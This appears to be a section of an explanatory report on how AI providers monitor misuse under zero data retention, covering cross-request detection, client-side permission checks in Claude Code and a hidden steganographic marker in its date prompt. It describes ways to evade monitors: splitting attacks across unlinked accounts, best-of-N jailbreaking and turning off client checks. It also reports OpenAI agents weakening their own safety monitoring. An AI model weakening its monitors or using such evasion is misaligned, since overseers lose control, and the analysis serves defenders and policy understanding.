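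A developer who forgets to set the "store" parameter creates a record under Google's rules but not under OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR). The data that providers still keep under ZDR matters more for confidentiality than for catching misuse, since they keep most of it to make a feature work or to fix faults.

The table compares the terms in late 2026. The Google row covers only its ordinary models.

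| Provider | How a customer gets it | What the provider stops doing | What it may still keep or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval for each organisation | Storing unflagged prompts and replies | Keep classifier results, for an unstated period; keep flagged text for up to 2 years; keep what the law requires |
| OpenAI | Approval, then a choice for each organisation or project | Storing prompts and replies for abuse monitoring | Act on safety signals; keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; keep flagged text after written notice |
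| Microsoft (Azure) | Application, open only to some customers | Storing text for abuse monitoring and having employees read it | Review text automatically; limit access; ask the customer to accept human review again |
| Google | Master agreement, plus changes to individual features | Logging suspicious prompts, which it otherwise keeps for up to 90 days | Keep data for features that the customer leaves on |

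### What an investigator can no longer read

Blocking still works under zero data retention (ZDR) because the classifier still receives the full prompt. This applies even to the Fable models, which Anthropic temporarily offers to some customers with ZDR.

Account enforcement also still runs, and ZDR doesn't hide the customer's identity. A company usually has to identify itself and pass an eligibility check to get ZDR, so the provider probably knows it better than it knows most API customers. Enforcement does have less information to work with, because the provider largely keeps its record of flags but can't go back and read text that wasn't flagged.

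Suppose the police tell a provider that someone used an account three weeks ago to prepare a break-in to a hospital's network. If the account has standard 30-day retention, an investigator with permission can read what the user asked and what the model answered. With ZDR, an investigator at Anthropic can read only the sessions a classifier flagged at the time, and one at OpenAI can see only what kind of alert there was. If the user split the work into harmless-looking questions, there may be nothing to find at either company.

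Storage also lets a provider catch misuse it missed earlier. When the provider learns of a new jailbreak, it can train a classifier to recognise the technique and run that classifier on the past month's traffic to find others who used it. For ZDR customers, the new classifier works only on future requests.

The loss is smaller within a single conversation, because a flagged request normally includes the earlier messages. If Anthropic keeps that request, a reviewer can probably see what led up to it, unless the client shortened the history. The reviewer still can't see other sessions or other accounts.

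Anthropic considers that gap serious. It argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a provider can't catch the most sophisticated misuse by analysing each interaction and discarding the data at once. Anthropic was defending an unpopular storage rule when it wrote this, but OpenAI agrees that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, even though it was competing for the same customers by promising to preserve ZDR.

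Most companies with ZDR are unlikely to be criminals, and they have contracts to lose, so the greater danger is a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. The thief's requests are made under the victim's organisation, so the victim's ZDR covers them too. Anthropic reports that such thefts have occurred and are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

### Contesting a flag without the records

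The missing text can also hurt innocent customers, because a person reviewing a flag needs the text to recognise a false alarm. Anthropic may still have the flagged session, which helps, but the surviving record is biased because it contains only what looked suspicious. If a penetration tester discussed the hospital's written permission in one session and wrote the attack code in another, Anthropic may have kept only the session with the attack code.

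At OpenAI, any text used to review an alert has to come from the customer. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts using their own systems, and customers who want to appeal can choose to share material with OpenAI.

On Azure, Microsoft emails customers when it has confirmed abusive behaviour and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. It advises customers with modified abuse monitoring to be ready to answer such an email, to avoid losing service. Microsoft may also ask them to accept human review again, which would give them less privacy but reduce the risk of future limits on their access.

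ZDR therefore makes the customer responsible for keeping the evidence, and some customers won't have it. Claude Code's local transcripts may have expired, or a cautious developer may have turned them off. Companies can normally retrieve copies of their employees' local sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, a tool for auditors that keeps them for six years by default, but Anthropic doesn't capture these sessions under ZDR. Unless a company keeps its own logs, for instance on a gateway, it may have no way to show that a flag was wrong.

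Keeping such logs gives up some of the protection ZDR provides, since someone could steal them or a court could demand them. But the company controls where they are stored and who can read them. The logs are probably worth the risk for a company that depends on the model every day.

### Storage as the price of lighter blocks

ZDR also makes it harder to get relief from mistaken blocks. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program except organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models, and those organisations may use the programme with ZDR only for internal work. A bank that has ZDR but no such exemption, and whose security team is repeatedly blocked by mistake, must therefore get an exemption, accept data retention or put up with the blocks.

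The rule overrides privacy settings in other companies' products too. The AI code editor Cursor offers a Privacy Mode. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, written for an earlier set of Claude models, says that Privacy Mode is off for any model a customer uses with the cyber safeguards lifted. The customer's normal setting still applies to other models in the same conversation. OpenAI has a similar policy for Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for security work, and approval for Daybreak does not include ZDR.

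This trade is reasonable for the provider. When Anthropic lets a customer write exploits, it lifts the blocks, which work without stored records. Stored records are then its main way to notice a stolen login or a tester who has exceeded their permission. For the same reason, a provider has grounds to keep the blocks strict for customers whose records it can't reread.

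## Detecting misuse spread over many requests

A real-time classifier evaluates a request using little more than the current conversation. Cross-request monitoring also needs a record of earlier sessions and other accounts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that their most capable models required this kind of monitoring, but they disagreed about who should keep the record.

### What one request can't show

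In August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse spread over separate conversations, according to The Next Web. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest that the person is preparing an attack.

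Splitting a task like this gets past a classifier without any clever wording, because no single request is harmful. Allowing each request is correct, since a classifier that blocked every question about remote access would mostly block system administrators.

Repeated attempts, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, instead exploit the fact that even a good classifier sometimes misses one version of a harmful request. An attacker can also divide either kind of work among several accounts so that no single account's history looks unusual.

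Stolen keys are also hard to detect from single requests, because each request looks ordinary on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A thief's requests stand out only against the owner's usual traffic, for instance if a key that has been used to summarise invoices for a year is suddenly used to ask about network scanning. Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report.

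Agents make it easier to divide up the work of an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that checks one helper agent's conversation may process only that agent's part of the attack. Agents can also cause harm that their users don't intend. OpenAI wants its monitoring to catch agents that keep acting after someone has told them to stop.

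### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any provider. The example assumes the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next.

Suppose each version of a forbidden prompt has a 0.5% chance of getting past all the safeguards. The chance that 300 versions all fail is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, so an attacker who tries 300 versions has about a 78% chance of getting at least one through.

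Suppose also that a classifier flags each try with a probability of 2%, and that three flags on one account trigger a review. If all 300 tries come from one account, they produce six flags on average. The chance of fewer than three is the sum of the chances of zero, one and two:

0.98³⁰⁰ + (300 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹⁹) + (44,850 × 0.02² × 0.98²⁹⁸) ≈ 0.002 + 0.014 + 0.044 = 0.06

The provider therefore reviews the account about 94% of the time.

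Now suppose the attacker makes ten tries from each of 30 accounts. The chance that a given account gets three flags is about 0.09%, and the chance that any of the 30 does is about 2.6%. The attacker is still 78% likely to succeed. The accounts still collect six flags between them on average, but the provider doesn't know that the flags come from the same attacker.

| What the provider knows about the 300 tries | Tries it counts together | Chance of a review |
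|---|---|---|
| They come from one account | 300 | 94% |
| They come from 30 accounts, and it has linked them all | 300 | 94% |
| They come from 30 accounts, and it has linked them in three groups of ten | 100 | 69% |
| They come from 30 accounts, and it has linked none | 10 | 2.6% |

Detection therefore depends on linking accounts as well as storing flags. A provider could keep every flag forever and still miss the 30 unlinked accounts, but even partial linking recovers much of the lost detection.

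The provider could instead review every account after a single flag, but this would affect many honest customers. A developer using a coding agent can easily send 1,000 requests in a month. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, that developer has a 63% chance of at least one flag and an 8% chance of three or more.

Monitoring also detects attackers more reliably than it stops them. Even if the attacker uses only one account and the provider closes it at the third flag, there is about a 49% chance that the attacker has already succeeded. The closure mainly limits what the attacker can do next.

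A monitor that checks only recent requests can miss slow attacks, just as it misses attacks split across unlinked accounts, because it sees only a few of the tries together. If it looks back 30 days, an account making ten tries a month looks much like one of 30 accounts splitting 300 tries between them. A single account would need two and a half years to make 300 tries at that rate, so most attackers would probably rather open more accounts.

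Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that misses one version will probably miss similar ones, and attackers learn from their failures. This dependence would change the percentages, but dividing the flags among unlinked accounts would still make them harder to notice.

### Counting flags and rereading text

The calculation uses only the number of flags, not the text of requests. Anthropic and OpenAI still receive flags under zero data retention (ZDR), so both can notice an account that is flagged repeatedly, but they can't go back and read its unflagged requests.

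Counting flags works against repeated attempts because the attempts cause flags. In Houze's example there may be no flags to count, so a monitor can connect the questions only if it has the earlier ones, or at least a summary of them, when the later ones arrive. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the research firm Greyhound Research, makes the general point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over that time.

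A provider could link accounts without storing prompts, for example by comparing payment details or network addresses. To link accounts by their near-identical prompts, it would have to keep the text or a fingerprint of it.

Stored transcripts can let a provider check for misuse after the fact, even if its classifiers were off at the time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly let outside contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers use it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of their flags, so Anthropic used a newer model, Sonnet 5, to screen the stored transcripts. Excluding authorised testing, Sonnet flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

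The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also revised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic could not have made this check without the transcripts.

Storing requests helps only if a person or a monitor reads them. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on only 0.2% of some kinds of internal request. ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at that rate. If a monitor samples requests at random at that rate, it has a 55% chance of missing all of an attacker's 300 requests. Anthropic may well check customers' traffic at a different rate.

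### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced the 30-day storage rule for Covered Models on June 9, 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By late November, it listed six Covered Models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to accept storage or do without the new models. Anthropic says those on Microsoft's Azure could keep ZDR for other work by creating a separate subscription for the new models.

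Anthropic also published a white paper on how it protects the stored data. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* gives its title as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. Many customers objected more to Anthropic having the data at all than to its security. Anthropic later acknowledged that a company that adds another "trusted data vendor" has to notify all its own customers and update contracts. Some firms also restrict who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be permitted to see them.

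Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The tests lose their value if the questions leak, even if nobody breaks a law.

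Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike its data-logging rule. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule, but considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the passage.

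Anthropic's published cases of misuse are better evidence for monitoring in general than for a special rule for Covered Models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and all its cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are not Covered Models and which eligible customers can still use with ZDR. But Fable 5 came out less than three months before the end of that period, and with strict classifiers. Anthropic's case for the rule also depends on what attackers could do with a stronger model, which nine months of attacks with weaker models can't establish.

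### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, five days after Anthropic's risk report, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it said would monitor across related requests while preserving ZDR. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic customers unhappy with the 30-day rule.

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that advises companies on AI, summarises OpenAI's instructions for setting up PSP:

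1. A safety classifier refers a request for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. PSP encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

OpenAI's automated systems can then examine related records together. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

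By this account, PSP keeps no record of a request unless the classifier refers it or the sampling rule selects it. PSP might therefore miss Houze's example, depending on how readily the classifier refers borderline questions and how many requests OpenAI samples. OpenAI also couldn't search all of the past month's requests for a newly discovered jailbreak.

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. For details, OpenAI refers developers to the technical white paper it had promised. Its documentation also offers a second version, "Private Retention with PSP", in which OpenAI stores the encrypted records itself and its staff may not review them unless the law requires it. OpenAI's promise to preserve ZDR is conditional, because after written notice it can replace ZDR with this version for a particular customer on particular models.

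### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff appeared to confirm reports of a similar plan. According to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, Douglas described a system in which data is stored in infrastructure that customers own and Anthropic provides automated monitoring.

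Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys, and have only automated systems review it, so a company that says it uses EFS has not necessarily chosen all three.

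Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had entered public beta by November 24. When EFS detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can load into its usual alert software. The Safety Case contains no prompts or replies, so the team has to look those up in its own storage. According to Pogorelec, EFS was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, but did not yet support Microsoft Foundry, where support was planned. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards.

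Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement is an overstatement. In late November, 30-day retention was still the default for every Covered Model. Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models for a limited time, as a bridge to EFS and for their own internal business applications. It could change or withdraw the offer, for instance after misuse.

The Stack explains that under EFS, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they gain control over where it is stored. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

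The table compares EFS, with all its options turned on, and the version of PSP for ZDR customers.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | ZDR with Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's cloud storage |
| Which requests it covers | A rolling window of traffic, of unstated length | Requests that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects, for 30 days |
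| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it turns on its own keys; OpenAI's key alone then can't decrypt a record |
| Who receives alerts | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI in reduced form |
| What the provider learns | Staff see no content, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no alert to them | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who can enforce | The customer, against its own users; Anthropic, through its existing enforcement systems | The customer, against its own users; OpenAI, on the basis of the alert |

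In August, Gogia said the two companies disagreed about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence for a case and the provider to keep the alert. With EFS, Anthropic gave up its claim to keep these customers' content. Under the terms it announced, Anthropic may keep even less than OpenAI, because the alerts go to the customer.

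Anthropic also doesn't use EFS data to train models or classifiers, Pogorelec reports. So if EFS detects a new technique at a bank, Anthropic may have to learn about it from the bank or from other traffic before it can train a classifier to block the technique for everyone else.

### The case for storing nothing

Both providers emphasise that their employees can't read the customer's data. DeepLearning.AI's analysis notes that this doesn't rule out access by their systems. To find a pattern, software written by the provider has to decrypt and read the text, wherever it is stored. A customer that holds the key can cut off access later but still has to trust the software while it runs.

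Technology can reduce the need for that trust. Tetali, who works on this at OpenAI, proposes "remote attestation", which lets one computer verify what software another is running. A customer could then check that the monitor is the program the provider described. Tetali also lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Each update changes the program, so someone has to check it again.

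Customers also don't know exactly what the monitor looks for. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two plans in August, neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe, and neither had published an independent audit of its design. Withholding the criteria makes them harder for attackers to evade, but a law firm then can't predict whether its work on a hacking case will raise an alert. Under the 30-day default, a false alarm could lead an Anthropic reviewer to read privileged documents. The firm's own staff would investigate instead if it used PSP, or EFS with fully automated review.

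Stored records can also be stolen or demanded by a court. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never had their data. DeepLearning.AI points out that neither provider has said whether a lawsuit against it could extend to logs on a customer's servers.

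Convective advises companies to treat the new records as their own responsibility. A firm that uses PSP may hold up to 30 days of encrypted prompts and replies that would not otherwise exist, and its access controls and deletion policy have to cover them. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not show that the period has to be 30 days. A shorter period would expose less data but make slow attacks easier to hide, and neither provider has published measurements that would help customers weigh these risks.

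The objection to Anthropic's original rule was strong for companies that had promised to control who sees their clients' information. Storing the data in those companies' own accounts resolves most of the objection, but it doesn't help a company that has promised that no copy will exist. For that company, the name "zero data retention" is misleading when monitoring is included.

### When the misuser is the customer

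EFS and PSP both rely on the customer to investigate. This is an advantage when the misuser is one employee of an honest company, because the company's security team is better able than the provider to match an alert to a person, read the conversation and ask a manager whether the work was authorised. The company is also better able to investigate a stolen key, because it knows what its own software normally does with that key.

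However, somebody has to read the alerts, and Help Net Security warns security chiefs that they now have to provide the staff. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, which have people on duty at night. A smaller firm may not see a weekend alert until Monday morning, which leaves a thief free to keep using its account. OpenAI can suspend the account in the meantime based on the alert's category and severity alone, but it would have to do so without seeing whether the alert was false.

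The arrangement is weaker if the dishonest employee runs the monitoring, because an administrator who controls the storage could dismiss an alert, delete records or withdraw the key. OpenAI's index should help because it lists the records that ought to exist, so a missing one would be suspicious. A careful company would also send the alerts to people who don't use the model for sensitive work.

The hardest case is a customer that is itself the attacker, such as a front company. An alert then warns the attacker that the monitor has noticed something, and the attacker controls the evidence. Under PSP, OpenAI also learns of the alert. It can suspend the customer or, after written notice, start storing flagged text for its staff to read. It can't make the customer hand over text already in storage, so it has to base its first decision on a label.

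According to Anthropic's announcement of EFS, flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". If Anthropic's staff receive no alert, a customer responsible for the misuse can ignore the Safety Case. Anthropic would then have to rely on its real-time classifiers, its ordinary enforcement and its choice of whom to admit. On the published terms, OpenAI's design therefore handles this case better.

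The admission process probably excludes most such customers, because a front company would have to pass an eligibility check and risk exposing the people behind it, when it could open ordinary accounts instead. Misuse is more likely to come through a legitimate product built on Claude. Anthropic allows certain products to extend the temporary ZDR option to their own eligible business customers, so the misuser could be one of those customers, whom Anthropic may know much less well.

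Neither announcement explains how monitoring would work across customers. Anthropic originally argued for storage on the grounds that it lets a monitor connect activity "across time and accounts". If every company holds its own data under its own encryption key, comparing the text of two companies' requests requires access to both stores. Attackers who use ordinary accounts don't benefit from this, because the provider still stores their text. An attacker with API keys stolen from several companies might benefit, because each company's alerts would cover only the requests made with its own API key.

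## Telemetry, modified clients and checks that run on the user's machine

The safeguards described so far run on servers that the user cannot control. A coding agent also sends reports about itself and checks its own actions on the user's machine, where the user can change the agent's settings or code. Such changes weaken only the provider safeguards that depend on those reports or checks.

### What the telemetry opt-outs stop

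According to Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, Claude Code can send four kinds of report in addition to the prompts, which it must send for the model to respond.

| Report | What it contains | When Claude Code sends it | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Latency, reliability and usage patterns | By default | The telemetry opt-out, which also stops the surveys |
| Error reports | Operational errors, sent to the logging service Sentry | By default | A separate opt-out |
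| Feedback | The full conversation, including code, which Anthropic keeps for five years | When the user runs the feedback command | A setting that disables the command |
| Session surveys | A rating and, if the user agrees to a further request, the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months | When the user answers | A separate opt-out |

Another setting turns off all of this "non-essential" traffic at once. For customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, metrics, error reports and feedback are off by default, though the surveys still appear.

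None of these settings changes the prompt, the reply or the credential, so the real-time classifier still receives the same text and the provider can still suspend the account. Anthropic might lose some clues about unusual clients, but the metrics it describes are mainly useful for finding faults and measuring use.

OpenAI's Codex also collects analytics by default, and one line in a configuration file turns this off, according to *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026). An employer can lock this setting for all its staff. The code that collects the data is open source, so anyone can check what it gathers. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a separate setting for feedback, which is on by default.

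"Telemetry" can also mean logs that a customer collects for itself. Codex can send a detailed record of its activity to the customer's monitoring system. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says this export is off by default and omits user prompts unless the customer chooses to include them. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) could turn it on to keep the evidence it would need to contest a flag.

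### Checks that the client enforces

The model sends each command it proposes to the client, which runs it, asks the user for approval or blocks it. Anthropic states that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". The user can write these rules and choose a permission mode, which sets how much the agent may do without asking.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The reviewing model blocks actions such as running freshly downloaded code, sending sensitive data to outsiders or deleting cloud storage in bulk.

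This reviewer checks whether the agent is going beyond what the user asked for, perhaps because of hostile instructions in a file it has read, whereas the real-time classifiers look for misuse. The user can therefore overrule many of the reviewer's decisions. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Another mode skips nearly all the prompts and checks. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't do damage. Rules the user has written to forbid particular actions still apply, but the user can delete those too.

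Anthropic is moving the review of actions to its servers, where it happens as part of the ordinary request to the model. Server-side review is optional, because a client setting can turn it off and make Claude Code send its own review requests instead. Claude Code also sends its own requests if a gateway drops the review results. If the server is reviewing a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code doesn't run the action. These rules handle accidental failures well, but Claude Code still enforces the verdict on the user's machine, so a modified client could ignore it.

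Turning telemetry off can affect these checks because the client then doesn't fetch feature flags, the remote switches Anthropic uses to turn functions on and off. Before version 2.1.302, this could cause some unattended runs to start in auto mode, so a user who changed a privacy setting could unintentionally have changed how much the agent did without permission. In newer versions, such runs start in Manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval.

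A separate setting turns off the web-fetch check. Before Claude Code's web-fetching tool opens a page, it sends the site's hostname (such as example.com) to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of unsafe domains. The tool doesn't send Anthropic the full address or the page's contents. The check still runs when customers use Claude through another company's cloud or turn off non-essential traffic. If a company's firewall blocks the check, the tool can't fetch pages until someone allows the connection or turns the check off. With the check off, the tool will try to open any address.

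Even with the check on, an agent with access to the command line can download a page using an ordinary program. Anthropic warns of this and says that a rule against a particular command is not a security boundary, because the agent could run the same program another way. For firmer limits, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that a command can reach.

Permission prompts and the web-fetch check are therefore the controls that users can turn off by changing the configuration. This makes sense because they mostly protect users from their own agents. An attacker who uses an agent against somebody else's network would probably turn them off at once to avoid approving each step. The provider then has to rely on the classifiers on its servers, which still receive the commands and results as part of the conversation.

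Client checks are more useful to an employer who manages the laptop. Anthropic provides managed settings, which employees can't override, that let administrators disable auto mode and the mode that skips checks. These settings apply only to Claude Code, so the employer also has to control which other programs employees can install.

The agent itself might also loosen the controls. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to watch them. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer stops Claude from typing into Claude Code's own interface, which it treats as an attempt by Claude to change its own permissions. It also stops Claude from launching another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox.

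### Programs that imitated Claude Code

A user can also replace the official client. This is normal on the API, where customers pay for the amount of text they process and can use any program. Anthropic's subscriptions instead charged a flat fee, up to $200 a month at the time, which covered use through Anthropic's own programs, within limits.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people use their Claude subscriptions outside Anthropic's programs. It identified itself as Claude Code in its headers, which are short labels attached to each request. In January 2026, Anthropic started blocking programs that did this. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", meaning the program that drives the model.

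A program writes its own header, so any other program can copy it. The server can still compare the header with the rest of the traffic. Shihipar said the unauthorised programs produced usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose, which suggests that their traffic looked different even when they sent the right header. Anthropic has good reason to keep the signs it looks for secret, because the makers of these programs could imitate those too.

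The new safeguards also led to mistaken bans when some users' traffic set off Anthropic's abuse filters, which automatically closed their accounts. Shihipar acknowledged the error and said Anthropic was reversing the bans. It had meant to block the programs and leave the accounts open.

Anthropic said the block was for reliability. When an outside program failed, users often blamed the model, and Anthropic couldn't easily find the cause. Many developers suspected the real reason was money. On the forum Hacker News, they compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Claude Code limits how fast customers can eat. An outside program without those limits could keep an agent working all night. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost over $1,000 at API prices.

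Both reasons are plausible, but the pricing motive explains the block better. Anthropic blocked outside programs where customers paid a flat fee but allowed them to use the API, where their problems are just as hard for Anthropic to diagnose.

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". The developer banteg thought it was gentle, since Anthropic could have closed accounts or billed people retroactively at API prices. OpenCode's makers quickly launched their own $200 plan, which reportedly used an enterprise API connection. They also said they would work with OpenAI so that people could use their Codex subscriptions inside OpenCode. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was apparently willing to support a kind of use that Anthropic had treated as a violation.

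The dispute shows that a provider can't assume requests come from its own client, so it can't count on that client's permission prompts having run. The dispute had little to do with dangerous requests, and Claude's trained refusals and the server's classifiers worked the same way on prompts from OpenCode as on any others.

Anthropic also stopped staff at xAI, a competing AI company, from using Claude through the code editor Cursor, although Cursor was a legitimate client. VentureBeat's sources described this as a separate action based on Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid using Claude to build a competing product.

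### A marker hidden in the date

From April to the end of June 2026, Claude Code contained a hidden check on some of its users. The Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed it. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* traces it to version 2.1.91, released on April 2. That version's release notes didn't mention it.

The check did nothing on a standard installation. It ran only if the user had set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's own, as people do when they use a company gateway or a reseller. It then worked in three steps:

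1. It looked at whether the laptop's time zone was one of two Chinese zones, Shanghai or Urumqi.
2. It compared the address with a list of domains and searched it for the names of Chinese AI companies.
3. It recorded the results in the sentence that tells the model today's date.

According to Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, the list had 147 entries, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and many services that resell access to Claude. If the time zone was Chinese, Claude Code wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. If the address matched an entry on the list, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three characters that look almost the same. Four possible apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, so each request carried three hidden bits. Hiding a message inside something ordinary is called steganography.

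The client sends the date sentence with every request, as part of the system prompt. Opting out of telemetry would therefore not have stopped the marker, since the published code checked only the address to determine whether to run. The prompt was also a clever place to hide the marker, because a reseller's server can strip out technical labels but has to pass on the prompt, and few resellers would have thought to examine an apostrophe.

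Shihipar confirmed the check on June 30, describing it as "an experiment we launched in March" that was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the check "for a while". Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, and resellers there profit by selling access to them. Chinese intermediaries were charging about $12 for a subscription that officially costs $100, according to a Washington Post report cited by it-daily.

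The marker's code had been in the client since early April, so the US export controls of June 12 could not have prompted it. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggested that they may have.

### How developers found it

A developer who writes as Thereallo examined version 2.1.196 of Claude Code out of concern for privacy, because coding agents can read files and run commands. Thereallo published the relevant functions in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Anthropic had compressed the code, which makes it tedious to read but doesn't conceal what it does, and had scrambled the list of domains with a simple cipher. The program had to contain the key in order to use the list, so anyone who found the key could unscramble the list.

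A patient user can read any check that runs on their machine, because the machine needs the full instructions to carry it out. The user can then remove the check or give it false information, and send the server a request that looks normal. OpenCode added a label that belonged to Claude Code, and a reseller could have removed the marker just as easily.

Developers were already looking closely at Claude Code. On March 31, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code, and people began studying them within hours, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. They found a function that apparently scanned prompts for signs of frustration. Even so, the marker went unreported for almost three months after its release, so scrambling the list can delay discovery even if it can't prevent it forever.

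### The reaction in China

*Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), a blogger's post on Huxiu, reports that Anthropic had just closed almost all accounts in China, including one of the blogger's two, when the marker was discovered. The post presents the marker as part of the same campaign. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that Anthropic used the marker to choose which accounts to close.

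On July 2, Alibaba told its employees that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and banned them from using it at the office from July 10. Shen (2026) reported the notice in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, published by the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba had a conflict of interest. It told staff to use its own coding tool, Qoder, and in June Anthropic had accused it of the largest known distillation attack on Claude, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026).

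The Chinese government responded on July 8. The industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database called Claude Code "a serious threat" and warned that the tool could send sensitive information to a remote server without consent. It told developers to uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade to a version without the code. Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

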